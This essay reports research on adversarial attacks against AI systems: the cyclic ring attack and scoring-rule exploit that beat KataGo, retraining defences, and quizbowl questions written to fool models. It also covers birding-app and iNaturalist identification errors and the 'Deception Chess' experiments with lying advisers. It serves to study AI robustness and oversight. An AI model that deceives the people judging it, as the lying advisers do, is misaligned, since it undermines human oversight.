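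Suppose Black's stones form a ring around a small, safe white group. If White also builds a wall around the outside, Black must enclose two safe points, break out, or capture some of the surrounding stones. Otherwise White can fill the ring's liberties and capture the whole ring. A competent human player treats a ring like any other surrounded group, but KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, often rates it as safe when it isn't.

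### An earlier attack through the scoring rule

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) found this flaw by training a second program, the adversary, purely to beat KataGo. The adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo, learned only from its own moves, and could run KataGo's network on any position to predict the reply. It started against early, weak versions and moved on to a stronger one whenever it was winning often enough.

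The first successful adversary exploited the scoring rules rather than using rings. It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo with look-ahead switched off, a setting at which KataGo plays about as well as a top-100 European player. The adversary claimed one corner and left a few stones scattered across the rest of the board, which KataGo controlled. KataGo passed, then the adversary passed too, which ended the game. Human players would normally agree that the scattered stones were dead and remove them, and KataGo would win easily. But these games used Tromp-Taylor rules, a scoring system for computers that has no such step. The scattered stones stopped KataGo's territory from counting, so KataGo lost.

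Some people objected that this wasn't a real defeat, because KataGo had passed when a sensible human might, with the game already won by human standards. Wang and colleagues replied that they had switched off KataGo's optional features for human-style play, and that it lost under the rules it was configured to use. KataGo's developer, David Wu, estimated that it had played between a few percent and 20% of its training games under essentially those rules, and no other set of rules was more common. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo's prediction after its last move was a win by about 135 points on average, when it was one move away from losing by about 86.

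The reply shows that KataGo misjudged the rules it was playing under. But a human referee would still have awarded KataGo the games, so the critics were right that the attack didn't reveal weak play in the usual sense. Wang and colleagues also stopped the attack easily by preventing KataGo from passing while it could still affect the result, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 games. They then trained a new adversary against the corrected version, and it learned to capture rings.

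### The ring attack

Wang and colleagues' new adversary, the cyclic adversary, gets KataGo to form a ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. Losing that many stones is disastrous under any scoring rule, so the objection to the first attack doesn't apply.

KataGo lost most of its games to the adversary even when it looked far ahead. Researchers measure look-ahead in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. At 4,096 visits, where Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best humans, the adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games. At 10 million visits, which can take more than an hour per move on a good home computer, it still won 72% of 50 games. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often didn't lower that estimate until one move before the capture.

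A score of 97.3% against KataGo would put the adversary about 620 Elo points above it. Yet Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a novice at Go, beat the adversary twice, by 65.5 and 36.5 points. *Human games*, the team's page of game records, notes that the adversary was handicapped because it predicted Wang's moves as if he were KataGo, but the team doubts that better predictions would have let it win. The adversary had learned one trick that works on KataGo and little else about Go. A single rating can't describe these results, because the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats Wang, and Wang beats the adversary.

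### Pelrine's games without a computer

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player on the research team, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. Pelrine placed a small group, got the program to surround it, then surrounded the resulting ring and cut off its escape before the program reacted. Pelrine also had to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game. In a game against KataGo at 100,000 visits, Pelrine had the inner group in place by move 36 and the ring surrounded by move 122. KataGo resigned at move 210.

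On the Go server KGS, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo and the strongest program available there at the time. In the other game, Pelrine captured the ring, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win. Pelrine also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start. According to *Human games*, a top human player with that advantage would be almost certain to beat anyone.

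Pelrine also used the attack against another program, Leela Zero, and won six of nine games at 4,096 visits. The adversary won only 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero. Leela Zero could use up to 40,000 visits in those games, but Pelrine also beat it in a game at 100,000. One likely reason for the gap is that the adversary chose its moves by predicting KataGo's replies, and Leela Zero often replied differently. Pelrine understood the plan, could adapt it, and played the rest of the game far better than the adversary did.

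An algorithm found the flaw, and a player understood it and used it against other programs. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the flaw before them. Once the method was public, other players used it to beat several leading programs, including FineArt, a closed program from the Chinese company Tencent. They didn't need access to a closed program's inner workings to beat it.

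Expert judgment was also necessary to work out where KataGo had gone wrong, although auditors usually rely on an engine to check people's claims about a position. Wang and colleagues had an expert player go through ten games that KataGo had lost at 1,600 visits and find the last position in each from which it could have won. With 500,000 visits, KataGo found a winning move in eight of the ten. The expert then picked five such positions from games that KataGo had lost at 1 million visits. KataGo still chose a losing move in all five when given 1 billion visits.

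### Retraining and three defences

KataGo learns by playing against itself. In December 2022 its developers began starting 0.08% of those games from positions with a ring attack under way. By May 2023 the original adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of 400 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different ring.

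In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) tested KataGo's continued retraining and two other defences by training new adversaries against each defended program.

| Program | Defence | Wins for a ring attack trained against it |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | None | 97.3% at 4,096 visits |
| KataGo, May 2023 | A small share of training games start from ring positions | 47% at 4,096 |
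| KataGo, December 2023 | More of the same training | 65% at 4,096; 27% at 65,536 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | The same, with positions from newer attacks added | 56% at 65,536 |
| Hardened KataGo | Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 42% at 65,536 |
| A new Go program | A different type of network | 78% at 65,536 |

The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research group FAR.AI. The adversaries had different amounts of training, so the table can't be used to rank the defences, but it shows that none of them stopped the attack.

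Go players contributed to the first defence by finding new arrangements of rings, which KataGo's developers added to its training positions. These positions grew to a few tenths of a percent of its games. But a new adversary won 91% of games at 512 visits by getting KataGo to give away two stones needlessly. KataGo then needed to take one stone back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position prevented it, and one of the adversary's dead groups came back to life. This "gift attack" worked less well when KataGo had more visits.

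For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the latest KataGo. After nine rounds, KataGo was harder to attack and rarely lost to the earlier adversaries, but the flaw remained. The final adversary still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits, and its training used about a quarter as much computing power as that of the program it beat. Another adversary, which had never played the intermediate versions, won 81% at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096.

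The third defence tested a theory about the cause. KataGo's network is convolutional and builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods. KataGo's developer suggested that the network might have learned a local way to judge whether a group is safe that fails for large groups. Tseng and colleagues trained a professional-level program built on a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant points directly. The original adversary, without further training, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits, and an adversary trained against it won 78% at 65,536 visits. Convolution is therefore not the whole explanation. Tseng and colleagues now suspect self-play, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never face an opponent that builds rings on purpose.

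Humans see only slight differences between the rings in these attacks and find them all about equally easy to defend against, but KataGo had to learn each variation separately. An expert could still carry out several of the attacks by hand against the defended programs.

In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested a network that combines convolutional and transformer layers. They had the original adversary play 720 games from positions that already contained a ring. It won 70% against a purely convolutional network and 24% against the mixed one. The mixed network may still be vulnerable, because they didn't train a new adversary against it. KataGo had also learned to beat the original adversary, but a retrained one then defeated it.

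The newest KataGo network in any of these tests dates from May 2024, so the tests don't show how vulnerable the current one is. A human did beat KataGo in July 2026, but without exploiting the flaw. 세계일보's *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, won a three-game match 2–1. According to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), Shin received two extra stones, worth about 17 points, and had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. In the second game, Shin chose an opening that left KataGo less room to catch up, then protected his lead. Pelrine, by contrast, could exploit the flaw to win even when KataGo received nine extra stones.

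### Quiz writers who can see a model's evidence

Pelrine had an algorithm's games to learn from, while the quizbowl enthusiasts in *Trick Me If You Can*, by Eric Wallace and colleagues, had an interface that showed how a model responded as they typed a question. It displayed the model's top five guesses and the point at which the model first got the answer right. It also highlighted the words that had most influenced the guess, either by estimating how much a neural network's confidence would fall without each word or, for a model that searched old questions for matching text, by marking the matches.

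One author's question about Johannes Brahms mentioned Karl Ferdinand Pohl, who had shown Brahms the theme for a set of variations. The model immediately gave the right answer, because Pohl's name appears in Brahms's Wikipedia article. The author replaced the name with "the archivist of the Vienna Musikverein", and the model changed its answer to Chopin. When the title *Variations on a Theme by Haydn* gave the answer away again, the author translated it into German.

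The highlights estimate which words affected the model's guess, so they come closer to a faithful explanation than an account written by the model would, and the author could test them at once by changing a word. They didn't always help. One author kept editing the highlighted words, failed to fool the neural network and gave up. Several authors said in interviews that the tool was most useful for revealing clues that had appeared in many earlier questions. The study didn't compare authors who used the highlights with authors who didn't, so it is unclear how much the highlights added.

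In total, 115 authors wrote 1,213 questions, 807 of them against the text-matching model and 406 against the neural network. To check that these weren't just bad questions, Wallace and colleagues mixed 60 of them with 60 standard championship questions and read them to experienced players. The players got 89.7% of the new questions right, compared with 84.2% of the standard ones, and answered the new ones earlier.

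The models did much worse on questions written to fool them. A third model, which the quiz writers had never seen, correctly answered 54.1% of ordinary questions but only 32.4% of those written against the text-matching model. Those questions fooled all three models, whereas questions written against the neural network barely affected the text-matching one. Questions that fool one system may therefore not fool another that works differently.

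Wallace and colleagues sorted 100 of the questions by what made them hard. In the largest group, 38%, familiar clues had been reworded. Another 25% required several steps of reasoning. One of these asked for the man honoured by the building where the "I Have a Dream" speech took place. The model answered Martin Luther King Jr., but the correct answer was Abraham Lincoln, because the speech took place at the Lincoln Memorial.

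### How quickly the questions age

Questions that defeat one generation of models may be easy for the next. Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, measured this with a method from educational testing. Like the Elo formula, it calculates the chance of success from a gap, in this case between a player's skill and a question's difficulty. They then gave each question a score:

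AdvScore = μ / (1 + δ) × (1 + κ)

Here μ is the chance that a skilled human answers correctly minus the chance that a skilled model does. The term δ lowers the score when expert humans disagree, which may mean that the question is ambiguous. The term κ, between 0 and 1, raises the score of questions that separate strong players from weak ones. If skilled humans have an 80% chance and skilled models 50%, μ is 0.3. With δ at 0.1 and κ at 0.9, the score is 0.3 / 1.1 × 1.9, or about 0.52. A negative score means that models do better than humans.

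The questions from *Trick Me If You Can* had the highest average score with 2020 models among the four sets that Sung and colleagues compared. By 2024 their average had fallen sharply to 0.13, and two of the other sets had dropped below zero.

The fourth set came from a new writing contest. Sung and colleagues had found that paid crowdworkers often wrote ambiguous questions, so they recruited trivia writers instead. The writers produced 399 questions, and 182 remained after an editor and expert players reviewed them. This set scored 0.31 in 2024. One question was which play you get by taking four away from a group that includes Barnard and Smith. The answer is Chekhov's *Three Sisters*, because Barnard and Smith are two of the Seven Sisters colleges. The newest models compared dated from the time of GPT-4 and Llama 3, and this set may well be easy for current ones too.

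The latest work in this line, *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), put 23 experienced players and 16 AI systems into mixed quiz teams. The systems used models that are already old, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The question writers targeted weaknesses such as precise recall for humans and indirect cultural references for models. On the questions that teams could discuss, the humans got 42.8% right before seeing any AI suggestions, while a randomly chosen AI teammate got 59.4%. Because the writers were also trying to stump the humans, these figures don't show how models would do on questions aimed only at them.

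The systems could still fail badly. One question began by describing a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat, and an AI player interrupted with "Willy Wonka" at 90% confidence, but the answer was Christ. AI players were wrong 29.4% of the time when they interrupted a question, compared with 20.0% for humans.

### Attacks and ordinary use

Anyone with the same system can repeat a successful attack, and David Wu independently confirmed both attacks on KataGo. But KataGo's 97% loss rate applies only to games against an opponent trying to build rings. To estimate how often the flaw matters in ordinary games, someone would have to count how often rings arise in them and how often KataGo misjudges those rings. Nobody reported the flaw for years, which suggests that such cases are rare, though users may also have trusted KataGo's evaluation and missed some.

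The results of the live quizbowl matches depended heavily on who chose the questions. A system from Studio Ousia beat a team of experts 475–200 on ordinary questions, but lost 300–30 to a comparable team on questions written to defeat the text-matching model. A user couldn't judge from either score alone how reliable the system would be on their own questions. Similarly, someone who pays bounties for flaws will learn which failures exist but not how common they are.

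A failed attack is even harder to interpret. In the nine rounds of hardening, three intermediate versions of KataGo seemed fairly resistant to the adversaries trained against them. The final adversary then beat all three, so Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier adversaries had got stuck.

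## Birders and naturalists review AI in daily use

Birders and naturalists come across AI mistakes in ordinary use, without trying to cause them. Millions of people identify birds with a phone app, and many add the results to databases that scientists use. Volunteers check the doubtful records, usually from a photograph, a recording or the observer's brief description, without a confirmed identification to compare against.

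### How Merlin names a bird from its song

Merlin is a free app from the Cornell Lab of Ornithology. Its Sound ID feature, launched in 2021, turns sound from the phone's microphone into a spectrogram, a picture of how pitch and loudness change over time. A neural network trained on recordings of known birds then matches the picture to a species. According to Audubon's *Merlin Is Magical, but It Still Makes Mistakes*, Sound ID analyses three seconds of sound at a time.

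Merlin also accounts for where and when the user is listening. eBird's *Merlin Sound ID*, a guide for birders in Wisconsin, explains that the app compares its candidates with eBird's charts of local species and often leaves out those that would be unusual there. A general-purpose model may ignore location even when the user supplies it. Kyoseva (2026), in *New study maps where AI species identification fails*, describes a camera-trap photograph of a small marsupial in Colombia. The model was given the country but named a mammal not known to live there, and an expert had to correct it. A filter like Merlin's would have ruled out that answer but might not have produced the right one.

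The three-second window explains some of Merlin's errors. A mockingbird copies other species, and three seconds of a good copy sound like the original. A person who keeps listening hears the bird switch to another song, but Merlin doesn't connect one three-second clip with the next. It is also less accurate where it was trained on few local recordings. A reader of the birding blog 10,000 Birds complained that in central Mexico it often suggests birds from the United States and Canada that don't occur there.

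### Merlin and human observers in the field

Goodman's *Humans outperform Merlin Sound ID in field-based point-count surveys* compares people with Merlin in point counts, in which an observer stands in one place and records the birds within a set distance. In 2023, Goodman and staff at the Schoodic Institute ran 144 counts with both a person and Merlin.

The people made 382 detections and Merlin made 222. The people got 92% of their identifications right, and Merlin got 86%. Merlin reported 12 species that weren't there. It correctly identified four species that the people missed, while the people found eight that Merlin never got right.

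Merlin's main weakness in these counts was missing birds rather than misnaming them. An eBird reviewer would get the opposite impression, because a missed bird produces no report to review. Checking an AI system's submissions can show how often it is wrong, but to measure how much it leaves out, someone has to do the same task alongside it, as Goodman's team did.

A list of species can also be less accurate than the 86% figure, which counts every identification. A common bird that Merlin names correctly at dozens of sites raises the figure dozens of times but appears only once on a birder's list for the day. A single false detection is enough to add a wrong species to that list.

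When Goodman's team ran Merlin on two devices at once, the devices produced different species lists in 57% of counts, perhaps because their microphones or positions differed. Anyone checking Merlin's answer therefore needs the original recording, since a second phone at the same spot may well give a different answer. Goodman recommends using Merlin as a second observer, with a person settling disagreements.

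### The Philadelphia Vireo

The Philadelphia Vireo is an uncommon migrant over much of North America, and its song is very similar to that of the common Red-eyed Vireo. Telling them apart by ear is hard even for experienced birders and depends on the song's rhythm over more than three seconds. Reviewers told Audubon that Merlin had caused a large increase in reports of the Philadelphia Vireo.

A small error rate can have this effect when one species greatly outnumbers the other. Suppose that 100 Red-eyed Vireos sing for every Philadelphia Vireo, and that Merlin mislabels 2% of the Red-eyed Vireos as Philadelphias but identifies every Philadelphia correctly. It would then report three Philadelphia Vireos, and two of those reports would be wrong. A reviewer would have good reason to distrust most of its reports of the rarer species, even though it identified about 98% of the vireos correctly.

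Drew Weber, who manages the Merlin project, offered another explanation, that birders had probably overlooked Philadelphia Vireos for years and Merlin was now finding them. Weber noted that Merlin had also increased reports of high-pitched species such as the Blackpoll Warbler, which people with high-frequency hearing loss easily miss. This explanation is plausible. If there are too few past records because people missed the bird, a reviewer who rejects new reports for being unexpected will preserve the error.

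Both explanations could be partly right. Cornell could measure how much each contributes by having experts listen to a random sample of full recordings without knowing what Merlin had suggested. According to the Wisconsin guide, Merlin confused the two vireos so often that the Philadelphia Vireo is no longer an option in the app. Removing it prevents correct suggestions of that species as well as false ones.

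### The reviewers' work

When a report exceeds eBird's local limit for a species, it goes to a volunteer reviewer. Marie Hosch, who has reviewed records from north-east Florida since leaving high school, described the job to the birding blog 10,000 Birds. Most reports take seconds because the observer has attached a clear photograph or recording. If something is missing, Hosch sends the observer one of eBird's prepared messages, edited to fit. Hosch marks a questionable report unconfirmed if the observer doesn't reply. A strange call can take much longer because Hosch may need to ask other experts or phone a fellow reviewer. A handful of reports arrive each week in summer, and often five or more a day in winter. The material reward is a free subscription to Birds of the World, a reference site.

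The most common mistake Hosch sees is assuming that Merlin is always right. Some observers report extremely rare birds with no evidence beyond the comment "confirmed by Merlin". When they attach a recording, it usually shows that the identification is wrong. Tim Carney, a reviewer in Maryland, told Audubon that up to 50 reports in a typical migration season used to require an email to the observer, and that the workload had grown dramatically in the past couple of years. Nobody has published a count of the extra work across eBird, but these individual accounts come from different states and describe the same problem.

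The Wisconsin guide tells birders not to report species that only Merlin detected, and it states that "Merlin IDed it" is not a valid comment on a flagged record. Twenty Merlin identifications of the same singing bird are no better than one, because whatever caused one misidentification will probably cause others.

Reviewers also see only a biased sample of Merlin's errors. A Little Ringed Plover in Arkansas, which Merlin suggested and someone reported, stands out because the species is native to Europe. If Merlin suggests a common local bird that isn't there and someone reports it, the record contains nothing unusual for eBird to flag. Merlin's location filter adds to this bias by removing many of the absurd suggestions that a reviewer would catch and leaving the plausible ones that pass unnoticed.

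Errors can also feed back into the app. The Wisconsin guide warns that a single record of a rare species on the local chart can make Merlin more likely to suggest it. If a reviewer accepts one false report, Merlin may therefore prompt more reports of the same bird, which will seem to support the first.

The problem persists after several years of warnings. In June, Duchesne (2026), in *Why you shouldn't rely on this popular birding tool*, was still testing the app to find out why some of its guesses are wrong. In July, Coleman (2026), in *My favorite bird identification app will soon feed a huge biodiversity database*, reported that Merlin's sound recordings would soon go into eBird. This could help reviewers if they can play the audio, but it could also give them many more records to check.

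### Merlin checks the birders

Since 2025, eBird has also used Merlin's photo model to check people's identifications, running it on every picture users upload with their lists. The model draws a box around each bird it finds and gives each box a species and a score. It suggests a correction only when it is confident both that the reported species isn't in the photo and that the photo shows another species known to occur in that region on that date.

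Cornell deliberately made Merlin cautious, and users who disagree with it can keep their own identification and explain why. Because of this caution, the absence of a message is only weak evidence that a label is right. Merlin shows no message when its identification matches the user's, but also when it finds no bird, can't identify the bird, or detects too large a flock. It also shows none when its alternative would be unusual for the place, so it won't correct someone who photographs a rarity and labels it as a common bird.

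The check is also less independent than it appears, because it uses the same technology as the photo feature in the Merlin app. A beginner who identifies a bird with the app and then uploads the picture may see no warning because both versions make the same mistake. Both were trained on photographs labelled by eBird users, so they may also repeat mistakes that birders commonly make. When the check hasn't flagged a label, a human reviewer should not treat that as independent confirmation.

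### How often iNaturalist's agreed names are right

In January 2024 iNaturalist began testing how often the names its members choose by vote are correct. iNaturalist's *We estimate the accuracy of Research Grade observations to be 95% correct!* reports on the first experiment, which used 1,000 randomly chosen observations.

Members needed at least three "improving" identifications of a species or group to validate observations filed under it. An improving identification is the first to propose a name that the community later accepts. The site contacted 1,232 members and 887 took part, with an average of four checking each observation.

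Of the 1,000 observations, 534 were Research Grade. The validators found 13 of these wrong and 14 uncertain, which leaves 95% correct. For eight of the 13, the validators chose a different species or group. Three had a more specific name than the evidence supported. The other two combined photographs of different organisms in one record, so no single name could fit. By that May, members could vote on whether the evidence in a record related to a single subject.

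Validators disagreed on four of the 14 uncertain records. In three of these, one validator thought the existing name was probably correct and another thought the photograph couldn't rule out a similar species. iNaturalist's rule of thumb was to accept a name if the chance of an alternative was below about 1%, but people judge such chances differently.

Later rounds, with samples of 1,000 and then 10,000, gave almost the same result. iNaturalist's *Observation Accuracy Experiment v0.4 is Underway* (2024) brought the total to 22,000 observations, including 12,464 at Research Grade, and the estimate was still 95%. With that many records, the sampling error is less than half a percentage point either way, but a larger sample can't remove a bias that every round shares.

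The average also depends heavily on easy species. One participant in the first experiment pointed out that nine of the 12 African animal species in the sample were unmistakable. Even after 22,000 observations, iNaturalist had too few records of rare species to estimate their accuracy with confidence, though these are the records whose accuracy a user would most want to know.

### Judging a community by its own members

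Validators could see the identifications already on the records, so participants objected that the validators might just endorse them. Scott Loarie, who ran the experiments for iNaturalist, replied in the comments on the site's first results that hiding the identifications would matter if the aim were to measure the validators' skill rather than the accuracy of the records.

That reply doesn't answer the objection. Suppose 10% of the names are wrong, and validators who see them let half of the errors through. The experiment would then report 95% accuracy when the true figure was 90%. Another member offered a better defence by pointing out that museum taxonomists also see earlier labels when they re-examine a specimen. This is a good reason to trust a careful expert, but it doesn't show how often a busy volunteer with 50 records to check just agrees. To measure the effect directly, one participant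 proposed giving the same difficult records to two groups, only one of which could see the earlier names.

iNaturalist had planned a blind test years before. Loarie (2017), in *obs jakob and wouter have ID'd*, proposed recruiting independent specialists and hiding the community's opinions from them. An early sample of 1,156 expert identifications, which iNaturalist's *Identification Quality Experiment Update* (2017) describes, matched or refined the existing name 88% of the time and contradicted it 8% of the time. The 2024 experiment found 5% of names incorrect when it included records that still needed identification. The higher rate of disagreement in 2017 is what one would expect from more independent judges, but the samples and definitions differ too much for this to be strong evidence.

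The way validators qualify causes another problem. Loarie acknowledged that someone could label a thousand unknown insects "honey bee", get three right by luck, and qualify to check honey bee records. A participant in a later round, iNaturalist's 10,000-record test, noticed that if members often give a species' name to a lookalike, the people who qualify to check those records are those with a history of using that name. An expert who would leave all of those records at genus level (the broader group) may not qualify.

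An outside comparison suggests the community is still doing fairly well. Botany One's *The wisdom of green thumbed crowds brings expertise to western australia* describes a 2025 study by Thomas Mesaglio and colleagues, who recruited 50 experts to review iNaturalist's plant records from Western Australia. Of about 7,000 records that already had a species name, 92% were correct. Western Australia has around 11,000 native plant species and no complete guide to them, so this is a demanding test. The result makes it unlikely that the error rate behind the 95% figure is very high, at least for plants.

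iNaturalist uses AI to suggest identifications automatically. In the forum thread *Identification Quality On iNaturalist*, the site's staff explained that they test the vision model against the community's identifications, not an expert standard, so the model is scored as correct when it repeats the community's mistake. Biological Records Centre's *Image recognition in iRecord* describes a similar arrangement in Britain, where a classifier is trained each year on verified records. Corrections to those records can be used to train the next version, so careful checking improves the model over time, while careless checking would make it worse.

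### Turning volunteers' comments into explanations

iNaturalist's vision model suggests a name without giving reasons. In 2025 the organisation received $1.5 million from Google, as Scientific American reported, to explore using generative AI to supply them. It hoped to explain why the model had suggested a species and how to tell that species from similar ones.

Members' comments can explain how people distinguish two butterflies, but not what the vision model used. One member remembered the model suggesting a seal halfway up an inland mountain, and thought it relied on the background of photographs. A person's tip about wing markings wouldn't faithfully explain a suggestion based on the background. A critic in the forum thread *What is this* observed that the existing model at least couldn't make false statements, since it doesn't write text.

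The trial that followed, ID Summaries, avoided this problem by presenting its text as identification advice, separate from the vision model. According to iNaturalist (2025), 28 prolific identifiers and four staff members let the site use their 1,269,580 comments. The team removed comments of fewer than ten words and those on records without a species name, which left 182,287. It then kept only species with at least 50 comments from at least three people, and selected the top 150.

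Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, condensed the comments on each species into short tips. Readers could open the original comments and vote on both the comments and the tips. Staff collected the votes for the next version, but the votes didn't change anything automatically. The demonstration went online on its own site on 3 December 2025.

### What the experts found in the tips

Members began finding problems in October, when iNaturalist showed an example about the monarch butterfly. The example repeated a point in different words, used terms a beginner wouldn't know, and didn't mention another similar species, the queen.

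Regional variation was a more serious problem. The team had used comments from a contributor who mostly identifies common garter snakes on the Californian coast, where they nearly always have red heads. Those in the east look quite different, so part of the advice was wrong for them. The contributor thought the model had done a good job with two Californian newts that people often confuse. Others noted that a tip may hold for adults but not for young animals. Each original comment was about one photograph from one place, but the summary could turn it into a general rule.

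iNaturalist agreed that it needed to improve how the tips handled region and comparisons between species. Readers could follow the links to find out where each comment came from. But a participant in the thread *Exploring New Ways to Learn from iNaturalist's Community Expertise* predicted that most would read the summary and never open the comments. The same participant thought that the tips were misleading in ways that only someone who already knew the species would notice. If an expert had to check everything anyway, the site might as well quote the expert.

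A member tested one of the tips and posted a detailed account. The tip was to identify the convergent lady beetle by the two pale lines that slant towards each other behind its head. The member used the lines to identify a number of photographs, then came across a discussion of a related species that can have them too, and later found that a third species shares them. The comments behind the tip had compared the beetle with a different group of ladybirds, from which the lines reliably distinguish it, but not with its closest relatives.

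The convergent lady beetle has more than a hundred times as many records as either relative, so the member had probably named every photograph correctly. Someone who checked only those names would have concluded that the tip worked. But the tip left something out, much like the chess commentaries that made no false claims but missed the point of the move. The omission would matter mainly when one of the rarer beetles turned up.

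Another member suggested three possible causes: too few contributors, a prompt that put too little emphasis on similar species, and the comments themselves, which usually compare only the two or three names under discussion for a photograph. The author of a field guide starts from all the species in an area and works out how to tell each from the rest. More comments might fill some of the gaps, but the summary would still lack any comparison that no commenter had made.

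Some experts liked the results. One, who described themselves as the site's top identifier of *Lucilia* flies in the Americas, found the tips more coherent and helpful than the original comments, which approached the same feature from several points of view. This opinion is useful because specialists are the most likely to notice errors. It may also be compatible with the complaints, since a summary can work well for a group in which experts repeat the same few features, and badly for a snake species whose colour varies across a continent.

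### Labour, consent and motivation

The trial relied on members to find the errors, but one participant had the impression, not based on a count of votes, that very few people were using the feedback tool. The participant wondered whether nobody in the discussion could check the tip for eastern poison ivy, one of the best-known plants in the eastern United States. The thread contains several reasons why experts might have stayed away.

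Some users thought the voting buttons were too vague to be useful. Others didn't want to review automated text they couldn't edit, and said they would rather write a shared guide. One critic refused on principle to help improve the tool and planned to leave the site. If people who dislike such a tool refuse to rate it, the votes will come mostly from those who like it, and the ratings will be too favourable.

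The volunteers were already doing a lot of work, had no contracts, and could stop at any time. The fourth accuracy experiment began just after a week-long identification event, and one member commented that they never wanted to identify anything again. The New Englander who had objected to receiving records from elsewhere got 108 in that round, spent five hours on them, and asked iNaturalist to leave them out of future experiments. *74452 taxonomy strike* concerns a separate dispute, in which an expert stopped identifying altogether because identifiers weren't told when users blocked them.

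All 32 contributors to ID Summaries had agreed to take part, so the dispute about consent was over what would happen if the project grew. Some members asked for a promise that it would remain voluntary, and a few talked of deleting their accounts or comments. Another argued that everyone had already accepted terms of use broad enough to cover the project, and that removing comments in bulk would ruin conversations other people relied on. That may be right legally, but it wouldn't have reassured anyone, because members had written their comments to help a particular person with a photograph, and many felt differently about supplying text to a language model.

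Members also raised concerns about motivation. One, who mostly sorts unidentified records, wrote that every claim that AI was better or faster made them less willing to identify. They feared having to correct a program endlessly instead of talking to people. Another member, with a background in psychology, replied that brief contacts with fellow enthusiasts made the site rewarding, and that AI couldn't offer them. iNaturalist's staff answered that human identifications would always be essential, and that they hoped displaying people's comments with links would lead to more conversation.

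Some members said they would write more or better comments if more people would read them. One had begun repeating the same comment on many records to help the model settle on accurate advice, but any system that gives weight to repetition would then treat one person's view as widely shared.

### From summaries to search

iNaturalist dropped the summaries in 2026. In the forum thread *Is the iNat directorship taking iNat in the right direction*, staff announced early in the year that, after what they had learned from the December trial, they would build a way to search existing comments "without summarizing or altering what identifiers have shared". This was close to what many critics had asked for.

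The replacement, Identification Tips, was available by June. According to iNaturalist's *How to use Identification Tips*, members nominate helpful comments and vote on them, and each species' page displays those with the most support verbatim. Authors can withdraw their nominated comments at any time. Readers can open the original conversation or filter the comments, for example to see only those on larvae, which addresses some of the complaints about context and life stage. A member responding to the site's June 2026 update loved the feature.

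The new system avoids errors that a language model might introduce, but not those in the comments. The advice about the lady beetle's converging lines could still win many votes, because it works for nearly every beetle that readers are likely to see. To vote, a member needs an account at least 30 days old, a confirmed email address, and either 50 observations or 100 identifications for other people, of any species. A beetle specialist's vote counts the same as that of someone who has only identified garden birds.

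## Whether a weaker player can judge a stronger adviser

AI systems surpassed experienced human players at chess and Go some time ago, and by 2026 OpenAI's models had also beaten the best human programmers. Hobbyist experts will therefore often have to judge proposals from a system that is better at the task than they are. How well they can do this depends on how much easier it is to check an answer than to find one, and on how people treat advice they can only partly check.

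### Why checking may be easier than producing

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) says that evaluation is generally easier than generation because a judge starts with a single proposal and doesn't have to search through many possible answers. A chess player choosing among thirty legal moves may never consider giving up the queen, but may see at once that it forces checkmate when someone suggests it.

*Hard2Verify* (2025) found some support for this in AI models. Three models solved hard mathematics problems, and then both the models and human annotators marked each step of the solutions, with each model marking only its own. Each model consistently agreed with the annotators on a larger share of steps than it had got right. The two shares would have been equal if a model had approved every step, so the models must have rejected more incorrect steps than correct ones. But each model was checking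 its own work, not a stronger model's.

The advantage can also disappear when a problem has many right answers. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) compares this to darts, where a bigger board is easier to hit but its edge may be hard to locate. A club player can easily find one of fifteen reasonable moves in a quiet chess position, but may be unable to tell whether another move is slightly worse.

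Checking a chess move also involves a search, because a move is good only if the opponent has no strong reply. That search is short for a forced checkmate in two, but for a move whose benefits appear ten moves later, it may be nearly as hard as choosing the move.

The argument against weak judges is that as the gap in skill grows, the adviser's reasons depend on longer sequences of moves that the judge can't follow. The judge must then rely on general principles, such as keeping the king safe or trading pieces when ahead. A dishonest adviser can cite principles as easily as an honest one, and only the details of the position determine which principle matters.

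Whether a weaker player can judge a stronger adviser depends on more than the gap in skill. Pelrine was far weaker than KataGo but could see that its rings of stones were in danger. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves got better at anticipating them, so study may help a judge understand a stronger adviser a little better.

### Two games with lying advisers

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested using chess to test whether people could rely on untrusted AI systems for safety research. A weak player would get advice from three stronger ones, two of whom were lying. Zane, a user of the discussion forum LessWrong, organised two such games and described the first in *Deception Chess* (2023).

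The first player, Alex, played at very roughly 800 to 900 on the US federation's scale, and his three advisers at about 1500 to 1600. Zane was the honest adviser, and two other users, Adam and Aphyer, were the liars. Alex played against a Chess.com bot that Zane estimated at 1200 to 1300. He and his advisers discussed the moves in a group chat for about two and a half hours.

Alex won. He concentrated on judging the moves and made little effort to work out who was lying. He believed every move he played had come from at least one adviser, took agreement among all three as a strong sign that a move was good, and avoided positions that looked risky. The advisers often suggested moves that he recognised as good but wouldn't have considered himself. He said this made evaluating moves much easier than finding them.

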